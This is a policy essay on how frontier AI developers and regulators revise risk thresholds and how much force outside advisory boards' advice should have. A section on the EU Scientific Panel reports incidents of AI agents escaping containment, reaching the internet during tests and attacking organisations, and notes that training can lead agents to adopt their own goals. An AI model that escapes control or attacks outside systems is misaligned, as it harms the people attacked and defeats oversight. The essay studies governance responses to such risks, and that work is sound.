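In practice, it can be hard to tell clarifying a threshold from moving it. Anthropic has a threshold for automated research, which a model can meet by doubling the pace of AI progress. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other obstacles kept the overall pace constant, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The reasoning is sensible enough,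 but it is about what counts as dangerous, so this revision should be treated as moving the threshold. When Anthropic reworded the same threshold three months earlier, it described the revision as mostly clarification but acknowledged "some substantive changes".

Even whether a revision loosens or tightens a threshold can be unclear. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with experts to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A revision in May raised the capability required, so that a model must be able to substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists, but lowered the damage required to a level comparable to that of COVID-19. Board members would probably disagree about whether the threshold became looser or tighter overall.

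### Fixed thresholds and freely changeable ones

A threshold that never changes becomes outdated. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. After two years, a developer could use about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model that once took 10²⁵, and the EU's presumption of systemic risk would no longer apply to it. The rule would have become more lenient even though its text had not changed. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware would push more models above the threshold, including harmless ones. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, consider it entirely plausible that a threshold would miss some risky models and capture some harmless ones at the same time.

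Capability thresholds also become outdated. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate and adapt by themselves. In October 2024, the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not need those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further tests.

A threshold doesn't bind an owner who is free to change it. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, according to its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The next version extended the interval to six months. The company says that the short interval led to rushed work and that the extra days produced better tests, which may well be true. Still, doubling a limit after a three-day overrun gives outsiders little reason to expect the limit to hold when compliance would delay a product.

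### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the most important test so far of how a developer handles this dilemma. In version 2.2 (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to follow the recommendations on its own.

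For its most capable future models, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay in a close race where even one relevant competitor cannot make that argument. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Version 3.1 added that the company may still pause in other circumstances.

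Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards for later models looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may be less safe.

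*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, mentions another of the company's justifications. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

Critics mostly objected to the broken promise. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that the old policy was unworkable and gives Anthropic credit for admitting this in advance. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes future agreements harder, among developers and between developers and governments. He quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who had earlier told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Another critic, Oliver Habryka, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the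 company. thezvi also fears that a careless rival will now serve as an excuse for almost any release.

The pledge always had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version widened this to cover any rival that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that the starting point changed in 2026. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and might lower them if rivals fell short, but it now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to prefer an honest policy to a pledge that the company would not keep. They also note that Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place and added regular public risk reports, although it still largely assesses itself.

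Anthropic's case is stronger for some parts of the rewrite than for others. A company's inability to achieve a safeguard alone is a reason to change the required action, and ambiguous test results are a reason to improve the indicators or specify what happens when tests are inconclusive. Neither is much of a reason to move a threshold, but version 3.0 did that too. The old policy had a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model had crossed it, the company would have had to explain in detail how it had contained the risk of misaligned goals. The new policy kept only a higher threshold, at doubling the pace of AI progress.

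Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold at an awkward time. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it had announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". A rewrite on this scale surely took much longer than two weeks, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so the sequence isn't evidence of bad faith. But nothing in the procedure prevented a convenient change. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose revisions, and the board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

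### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI wrote its exception into the framework in advance. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

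The rationale seems to be that a safeguard achieves less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, which is often correct. If a rival has published a model that explains how to make a pathogen, a filter on OpenAI's model mainly sends the would-be attacker to the rival's.

The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). One weakness is that OpenAI judges whether its own conditions are met. Williams and Freund describe the problem this creates in Anthropic's similar clause, where a company that wants to proceed has an incentive to argue that it adds little risk even when it adds a lot.

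The word "meaningfully" leaves room for interpretation. Suppose a rival's model contributes nine units of risk and OpenAI's contributes one. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards and its contribution rises to three, the risk from its own model triples, but the total rises by 20 per cent, from ten to twelve. OpenAI could call that a small increase. A third developer with the same clause would then use twelve as its baseline.

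It is also unclear whether the clause waives a requirement or changes it. The four conditions don't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards once the rival has repaired its own. An advisory board could ask for an expiry date, after which the developer would have to justify the weaker safeguards again.

### Updating thresholds by law

Legislators face the same dilemma, except that companies can't rewrite a legal threshold themselves. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and add benchmarks and indicators, when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission does so by delegated act, which needs no new legislation. Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after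 a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

In California, a state agency recommends changes to the thresholds and the legislature decides whether to make them. Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By January 2027 and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It has to consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Leaving the decision to the legislature protects companies from sudden changes by an agency, but the legislature can take a long time to act and may not act at all.

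That is still better than the state's previous attempt, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Arnold and Bernardo note that the bill's final draft had no updating mechanism apart from an adjustment for inflation. They attribute resistance to such mechanisms to worries that companies will face surprises, and that agencies will extend their powers too far or won't know enough to choose well. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) add that governments should be able to replace the metric as well as the number. Raising a compute threshold would not help much if compute were no longer a good indicator of danger.

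Both laws use these thresholds to decide whom to regulate, not when a model is too dangerous to release. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while the state checks their claims. Changing the legal thresholds would therefore not change the companies' own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, keeps the Preparedness Framework in use and does not tie it to legal compute thresholds. Developers thus still largely control revisions to the thresholds that matter most for release.

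### How small revisions add up

A developer could weaken a threshold substantially without proposing a large change. Suppose each revision allows 20 per cent more risk than the version before. After five revisions, the allowed risk is about 2.5 times the original (1.2⁵). A board that compares each proposal only with the current text might approve all five, although it would have rejected a single request to allow 2.5 times the risk.

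Thresholds can also drift towards caution. Five successive 20 per cent cuts to the allowed risk would leave about a third of the original, which might be far stricter than anyone intended. Some revisions don't change the threshold. For example, one of Anthropic's revisions, in April 2026, gave its trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

One remedy is to compare every proposed threshold with the original as well as the current one. Nobody can measure risk precisely enough to detect a 20 per cent change, so the comparison has to use something observable. A board could apply each earlier threshold to the newest model and record which ones the model would have crossed. If the model is below the current threshold but above three of the four earlier ones, the members should ask why.

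### A revision procedure for a board

A board and the developer need to agree on a procedure for revising thresholds before anyone proposes a particular revision. The procedure could include a review of every threshold twice a year. Arnold and Bernardo recommend predictable reviews to reduce surprises, along with the capacity to make quick updates in between. An early review would follow a serious incident, a test on which every new model gets full marks, or a rival's release of a dangerous model without safeguards. Anthropic already has one such trigger. In 2025 it committed to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it moves to a stricter set of safeguards.

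Whoever proposes a revision would state in writing their reasons, which of the four kinds of change it is, whether it loosens or tightens the policy, and which current or planned models it would move across the threshold. If a proposal combines several changes, the board would consider them separately, so that members don't accept a weakly argued change to a threshold because it came with a well-argued change to an action. Each threshold would also have a purpose clause, which Arnold and Bernardo suggest for legislation. If the clause reads "to prevent novices from causing an epidemic", members can check whether a new wording of the threshold still serves that aim.

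The developer would publish the proposal, with sensitive details removed, some weeks before it takes effect. It would also keep every old version available with the differences marked, much of which Anthropic already does.

While a model is near a threshold, nobody could loosen that threshold or the action attached to it. The charter would have to define "near". One workable definition is that a current model, or one in training, has met an indicator, or that the developer has admitted it can't confidently rule out a crossing. Anthropic's statement about Opus 4.6 would have met this definition, so the entry-level threshold would have stayed in force for the time being.

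Finally, loosening would take a larger majority than tightening. For a board of twelve, the rules might be:

| Proposal | Votes needed | While a model is near the line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an indicator | 7 | Allowed, if the developer reports old and new results |
| Tighten a threshold or action | 7 | Allowed |
| Loosen a threshold or action | 9 | Not allowed |
| Waive a requirement once | 10 | Allowed for one model, with an expiry date |

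A proposal would count as a loosening if it was unclear whether it tightened or loosened the threshold, as with Anthropic's new wording on novel weapons. The waiver needs the most votes because a developer will ask for one when a threshold blocks something it wants to do. Since the board only advises, the developer could still go ahead after losing a vote, but it couldn't claim the board's support.

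### Whether this entrenches mistaken caution

The procedure has a serious drawback. Developers sometimes set a threshold too low, as Anthropic did with its abandoned threshold for self-replication, and under these rules four of the twelve members could keep such a threshold in place. Frontier models may also stay near some thresholds for years, so a temporary freeze could become permanent. According to thezvi, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's version 3.0, defends that version by arguing that nobody knows enough to choose binding commitments wisely. If he is right, this procedure is the wrong response, because it would make bad commitments harder to undo.

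Part of the reply is that the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. If wrongly loosening a threshold would do ten times as much harm as wrongly keeping it, members should support loosening only when they are more than ten-elevenths, or about 91 per cent, sure that the stricter line is unnecessary. Requiring a larger majority is a crude way to ensure that confidence, because twelve members who are each 60 per cent sure would still vote unanimously to loosen. The board should therefore ask members how confident they are as well as how they vote. Where delay would do about as much harm as a missed danger, this argument does not apply, and a simple majority in both directions would be fairer.

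The procedure also lets the board correct excessive caution. Seven members can replace a test that raises false alarms, even during a freeze, and ten can waive a requirement for a harmless model. If the board has waived the same requirement twice for the same reason, the threshold itself is probably wrong, and the charter could let those ten votes end the freeze.

A developer that expects a threshold to be difficult to loosen later has a reason to set it leniently or vaguely at the start. To reduce this incentive, the charter could make every new threshold provisional for its first year, during which a simple majority could move it either way unless a model is close to it. Developers would then risk less by starting with a strict, specific threshold. If a developer still chose a lenient one, seven members could recommend a stricter threshold at the next review.

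## What force the advice has, and what happens when it is ignored

A developer can reject its board's recommendation of a stricter threshold, no matter how large a majority supports it. The board's charter or the law determines whether the developer must explain the refusal and whether anyone else learns of it.

### Three degrees of force

Private advice has the least force. The board writes to the addressee, who can follow or ignore the letter without outsiders learning which. Such advice can still be useful, because members can be blunter in private, and an executive who already doubts that a model is ready can use the letter in an argument with colleagues. But its effect depends on the addressee's willingness to listen, which is probably lowest when a delay would cost most.

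Under a duty to respond, the recipient still decides, but it must give its reasons, in public where possible, when it doesn't follow the advice. This makes rejecting advice more work. It also produces a document that a regulator, a court or a journalist can later compare with what happened.

A binding decision is not advice, and a body that can block a release shares responsibility for the outcome. Some bodies can make binding decisions on one kind of question but only advise on another.

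A duty to respond may also achieve little if the addressee can act before the advice arrives. Even a well-reasoned response may come after millions of people have started using the model.

### The powers of the EU's Scientific Panel

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act provides for the Scientific Panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out its detailed rules. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and can also help national authorities. It has no power over developers, so it can affect a company only by persuading an authority to act.

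The scientific panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert. Under the text of the Act in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole EU, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. Members can start preparing an alert at any time without being asked. To issue it, they need at least a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes on a panel of 60. Because the majority is of all members, not of votes cast, an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The panel's rules of procedure may soften this by letting silence count as agreement.

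Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide what to do. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) lists the options. The office can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model, or request measures, which under the Act can go as far as withdrawing the model from the EU market. The Commission can also designate the model as posing systemic risk, which brings further duties such as reporting serious incidents. If the AI Office decides to take none of these steps, it closes the alert.

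The AI Office is free to close an alert, because under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers after one. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* sounds firmer, since it describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but a recital explains a law and does not create duties. An alert therefore obliges the AI Office to do little more than make a decision. The two-week limit is also flexible, because the office can ask for more information and treat the alert as incomplete until it arrives.

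The panel can also ask for restricted information. To make a request, a rapporteur, the member who leads a particular task, needs the support of at least a third of the members, or 20 of 60. The rapporteur must show in the request that the task cannot be done without the information and that the request asks for no more than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to support the request, and it may refuse.

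| Request to the AI Office | Support needed | Can the office decline? | Must it give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information from a developer | One third of members | Yes | Yes, to the panel |
| Help for a national authority | The authority's own request | Yes | Yes, to the authority |
| Qualified alert about a model | Majority of members | Yes, by closing it | Not stated |

The last cell shows the most serious gap in these rules. The AI Office must explain itself to the panel when it refuses a document, but the European Commission's regulation doesn't require an explanation when the office dismisses an alert about a dangerous model. A separate AI Board of member state representatives receives regular reports on the panel's information requests and their outcomes. The office must tell the Board about measures it takes after an alert, but apparently not about alerts it closes. A one-sentence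 amendment could require the office to explain why it dismissed an alert.

Two smaller rules also weaken the alert. The Commission pays rapporteurs and their contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are not paid. Also, only the rapporteur and contributors, normally three people, may read the information that a request produces. If an alert based on that information passed with 31 votes, at least 28 of its supporters would have had to trust their colleagues' account of it.

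### What the panel did in its first six months

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel's first serious test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which involved more than 700 agents according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and attacked three organisations.

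OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the European Commission before they disclosed the hacks publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not yet compel further answers, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose models did not begin until 2 August.

The EU panel held a special meeting on 9 October, more than two months after the disclosures. By then the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. The brief found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and, more worryingly, that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. No authority had to act on that brief, whereas the EU panel advises a body with legal powers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had called the meeting.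 Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that she also mentioned incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. The members discussed the loss of control, whether people can still monitor advanced models, and AI systems that improve their successors.

As a result of the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security.

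The timing of the requests is a little uncertain. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office first sent large developers general questions about outside testing and monitoring, then on Friday 6 November sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who date the Commission's enquiry about the incidents to October. The AI Office needed the answers. Virkkunen said it had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

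The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. The AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions, and members began to define their work on evaluations, hacking, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They could also propose their own topics.

The panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert. Neither the European Commission's account of that meeting nor its page about the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions one. But an alert might not have been made public. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they contain confidential material, and the regulation doesn't specify whether an alert counts as either.

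An alert about these incidents would have achieved little anyway, because alerts exist to draw the AI Office's attention to a risk, and the office already knew and was asking questions. Bloomberg reports that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps not before January, though a spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. A violation can bring a fine of up to 3 per cent of a company's annual sales. So far the panel has had influence by working closely with an office that wanted its help, and nobody has yet seen what happens when the panel wants action and the office doesn't.

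The force of the panel's advice also depends on whether the Act covers unreleased models. Punto Informatico reports that some legal experts think it covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. If a court rejected that reading, the AI Office might have no power to act on even a well-founded alert about an unreleased model. Yet a board's advice is most valuable before release, when the developer can still easily change its plans.

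### The US reactor committee

Older boards have had their advice rejected, and American nuclear law shows how a legislature can respond. In 1956, a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, on Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission granted a construction permit two months later. It had also tried to keep the committee's letter from the public.

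Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law. Since then the committee has had to review applications to build or run a nuclear power plant, and its report, except for classified material, becomes part of the application's public record. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now issues the licences, can disagree with the committee, but it cannot skip the review or hide an unfavourable letter, as its predecessor had tried to do.

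In practice, the agency's staff first examine an application and write a safety evaluation. The committee reads it, questions the staff and the applicant, mostly in open meetings, and sends its letter to the commissioners before they decide. The staff customarily reply in writing and explain which recommendations they will follow, although the committee's main statutory protections are compulsory review and publication.

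This gives the committee an advantage over the EU's panel. Every reactor application goes on the committee's agenda by default, so no majority is needed to put it there. The EU panel has to notice a problem first, and then 31 members have to be worried enough to raise it.

The later history of Fermi 1 supports the committee's judgement only weakly. Some of the fuel melted in 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, but no dangerous amount of radiation escaped, and the committee's complaint had been about missing evidence in general. A better argument for the 1957 law is that it lets outsiders check the committee's judgement against what happened, whoever turns out to be right.

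An equivalent rule for frontier AI would prevent a developer from releasing a model until its board had reported. The rule would need a time limit, or the board could block a release by failing to finish its review. The pace of releases is a bigger difficulty, because a reactor takes years to build, while a large developer may release several important models in a single year. If a board needs six weeks for each review and a new model arrives every two months, its part-time members will be reviewing models about three-quarters of the time. The board would have to concentrate on models that might cross a threshold.

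A US executive order of May 2025 sought a similar focus from the reactor committee. It told the regulator to reduce the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and to focus its reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". That may be a sensible use of the committee's time, or a way to weaken it. The president could not abolish the committee, because only Congress can repeal the statute that requires it. A board that exists under a company's charter has no comparable protection from the company.

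### OpenAI, Anthropic and the joint industry body

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of insiders, gives advice, and a separate body can stop a release. Management can reject the group's recommendations and is not obliged to publish the disagreement, so the group's work is closer to private advice.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of directors. In September 2024, the company announced that the committee would oversee major releases together with the full board, and could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware placed the committee under the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The agreements also confirmed that the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

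That is formally a veto, but outsiders can't tell how often the committee uses it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined in late 2025 to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. To outsiders, a committee that privately forces changes before each launch would look much like one that approves everything.

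An outside advisory board could sit between these two bodies and send its findings to the committee as well as to management. The directors would have an independent opinion to compare with the Safety Advisory Group's, and managers could not keep unwelcome advice from the only people able to overrule them. This would give the board's advice considerable force even though it would not be binding.

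Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a slower kind of power. It can choose directors through a special class of shares with no claim to profits, but it can't use that right to veto a particular model. A new director takes months to make a difference, while a release can happen in a day. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it also said that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, a limit that the trust's advisory role tends to obscure.

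Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint standards body. A developer fears losing ground if it alone follows cautious advice. No single company's board can solve that problem, but a shared body could help. However, its standards will only be recommendations unless members face consequences for departing from them.

The American nuclear industry offers an encouraging precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The institute cannot close a plant, but it grades each one, and poor grades can raise a company's insurance costs. In the late 1980s, its head sent Philadelphia Electric's directors a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the chief executive and president left soon afterwards. But the government regulator had already shut the company's Peach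 Bottom plant after finding operators asleep on duty. The institute's criticism might have had much less effect without a government agency behind it, and frontier AI developers in the United States do not yet face an agency with comparable powers.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the American maker of Tasers and police body cameras, had one of the more serious advisory boards in the technology industry. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. The board's advice was not binding, but Axon had promised to consult the board, and both sides expected the advice to matter.

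In 2022 the board spent months considering whether police should try out drones armed with Tasers, and voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days after the attack, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, although the board's members had pleaded with him to hold back. His plan went well beyond the police trial that the board had rejected.

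Nine of the twelve members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project. The resignations appear to have influenced that decision, but they may not have been the only cause, since many other people had also criticized the plan.

A member can resign in protest only once, and resignations remove the members most willing to object. If the addressee keeps the board going with the remaining members and some new ones, its next vote may well be easier for the addressee to accept. Members who expect this may prefer to stay and hope to win the next argument. That can be a good reason to stay, but members can also use it to justify staying almost whatever the addressee does. If the addressee has a duty to respond publicly to the board's advice, members have an option between staying silent and resigning.

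Axon's board also lacked a rule about timing, so Smith could announce the drones first and discuss them afterwards. If the charter had required the company to wait two weeks after an adverse vote and publish its reasons, he would at least have had to explain why he disagreed with the board about police drones before he promised school drones. The wait might also have given him enough time to reconsider.

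### How often the US drug regulator follows its committees

The best counts of how often decision-makers follow expert advice cover the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose committees of outside experts vote in public on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. By regulation, the agency's commissioner alone decides what to do with the vote.

Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross examined advisory committee meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA disagreed with the committee's recommendation 22 per cent of the time. In about three-quarters of those disagreements, the FDA took the more restrictive course. Joshua Daval and colleagues examined votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2023 that the FDA's actions matched 88 per cent of them. The FDA approved the drug after 97 per cent of votes in favour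 of a first approval, but withheld approval after only 67 per cent of votes against.

The agency looks more cautious in the first count than in the second. In the first, when it disagrees with its committees, it is usually stricter than they are. In the second, it very rarely refuses a drug that a committee supports, but approves a third of those that a committee opposes. The counts may differ partly because they cover different decisions and follow them for different lengths of time. A company whose drug fails at first can return with better data, so an approval two years later may not mean that the agency ignored the committee.

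The overall rate at which advice is followed is a poor measure of influence. Suppose an AI developer submits 100 models to its board, and the board approves 90 and opposes 10. If the developer releases all 100, it has followed the board's advice 90 per cent of the time, but the board has had no effect on what was released. A better measure is how often the recipient changes course after unwelcome advice. Even this can overstate the board's influence, because a developer might have abandoned some of the models the board opposed anyway.

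The FDA's committees do reasonably well by that measure. If the agency withholds approval in two-thirds of the cases where a committee votes against a drug, advice can evidently influence decisions without being binding, though the committee and the agency's staff read the same data and will often agree independently. The committees also work under favourable conditions. Their votes are public, companies and investors watch them closely, and the agency, unlike a developer selling its own model, has no financial stake in the product.

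### The approval of aducanumab

The FDA's most notorious departure from its advisers was its approval of aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Two large trials had produced conflicting results. In November 2020, the agency asked its advisory committee whether it was reasonable to treat the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

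The agency approved the drug in June 2021 on different grounds. It used a faster procedure that accepts an indirect sign of benefit, and relied on evidence that aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Many researchers doubted that removing amyloid slows memory decline. At the November meeting, an agency official had told the committee that the agency was not relying on amyloid in this way, so the members never voted on the question that decided the case. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the 2023 count.

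American law requires the responsible official to document the rationale for a final decision after a committee's recommendation, and the agency published its reasoning on aducanumab at length. A duty to respond therefore doesn't guarantee that the recipient will follow good advice. The case also shows that the recipient can get around a negative answer by basing its decision on a different question. If a board found that a model had crossed a threshold, the AI developer could still release it on the new ground that its safeguards are strong enough, a claim the board had never examined. The charter should require the developer to return to the board whenever it adopts a materially different justification.

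Publicity had more effect than the duty to explain. Several large hospitals declined to give patients the drug. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted payment in 2022 mainly to patients in clinical trials. Sales were tiny, and Biogen announced in 2024 that it was abandoning the drug. The committee's vote gave doctors and insurers a respectable reason to distrust the approval, though it did not cause all of this. They would have had weaker grounds for doubt if the committee had advised in secret. A published finding about an AI model could similarly influence governments, insurers and large customers, even if the developer dismissed it.

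### Whether a board's findings should bind

The Oversight Board reviews how Meta handles posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law. The board's recommendations on wider policy are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

In 2023, the board considered a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence. It issued a binding ruling that Meta must remove the video, and a nonbinding recommendation that the company suspend his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

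The members argue for binding power on the grounds that a private company should not have the last word on matters that affect the public so heavily, and that an outside body can hardly provide a check if the company can disregard it whenever the result is inconvenient. When the board's founding co-chairs introduced it in 2020, they stressed that Facebook (now Meta) had committed to carrying out the board's decisions even if the company disagreed. Such a commitment can also benefit the company, because users and governments have more reason to believe that a decision was impartial if managers could not have reversed it.

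This argument seems stronger for frontier AI, since a dangerous model could do far more damage than most posts. It also addresses the main weakness of advice, which is that recipients feel the most pressure to ignore it when the stakes are highest.

Yet the case for giving outside experts the final decision is weaker for models than for posts. If the Oversight Board wrongly removes a post, the harm is usually small and Meta can restore it. Wrongly blocking a frontier model could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars and deprive people of a useful system, and the members who blocked it would bear none of these losses. Directors owe legal duties to the company and can be sued. Outside experts typically give a few days a month and know much less about the company than its staff do. If they had the final say, managers could also blame them for anything that went wrong. Stelling and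 colleagues found that safety frameworks often leave unclear who makes the final decision, and a part-time board with a veto could add to the confusion.

Companies can also weaken a veto by withholding information or keeping a matter away from the board. When the Oversight Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and only partly answered two. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, but could not stop them, because its binding power covers individual posts and not the policies that affect millions of them.

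OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. According to *The New York Times* in 2024, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval. The board could not block the test because nobody had submitted it for review. Microsoft first denied the report and then confirmed it.

On balance, the power to stop a release belongs with people who are legally responsible for the company, or with a public authority, rather than with an advisory board. This is a good arrangement only if whoever holds that power receives the board's advice directly and has to take it seriously. A middle course is to let an adverse finding delay a release for a fixed period, after which the developer can go ahead. A three-week delay, for example, would be short enough for most models to remain commercially viable and long enough for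 the directors to question management or for a regulator to intervene.

### What a duty to respond should contain

Existing bodies have parts of a good duty to respond, but none of them has all of it.

| Body | Does the addressee have to wait for the advice? | Must it explain a refusal? | Is the advice public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel (alerts) | No | Not stated | Unclear |
| US reactor committee | Yes | By custom | Yes, unless classified |
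| FDA committees | Not in every case | Yes, in its records | Yes |
| Oversight Board (recommendations) | No | Yes, within 60 days | Yes |
| Axon's former ethics board | No | No | At times |

Combining the best of these would give a fairly demanding rule. A developer would have to ask for the board's finding before training, using or releasing a model that might cross a threshold. If it intended to depart from that finding, a named executive would reply in writing, and the developer would do nothing irreversible until the board had read the reply. Sixty days would be far too long to wait for that reply, because a response that arrives two months after a release can only improve later decisions. The charter should therefore tie the deadline to the decision as well as to a number of days.

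The developer's reply would have to address the board's reasons. If the members think that a model failed a hacking test only because the testers gave it too little time, the developer would need to report the result of a longer test or explain why one would not change the conclusion. Replying "we have considered the board's views and remain confident in our safeguards" would not be enough. The developer should also state which recommendations it rejected. Otherwise, a company that follows four minor recommendations and rejects the one that would delay the release can claim to have accepted most of the board's advice.

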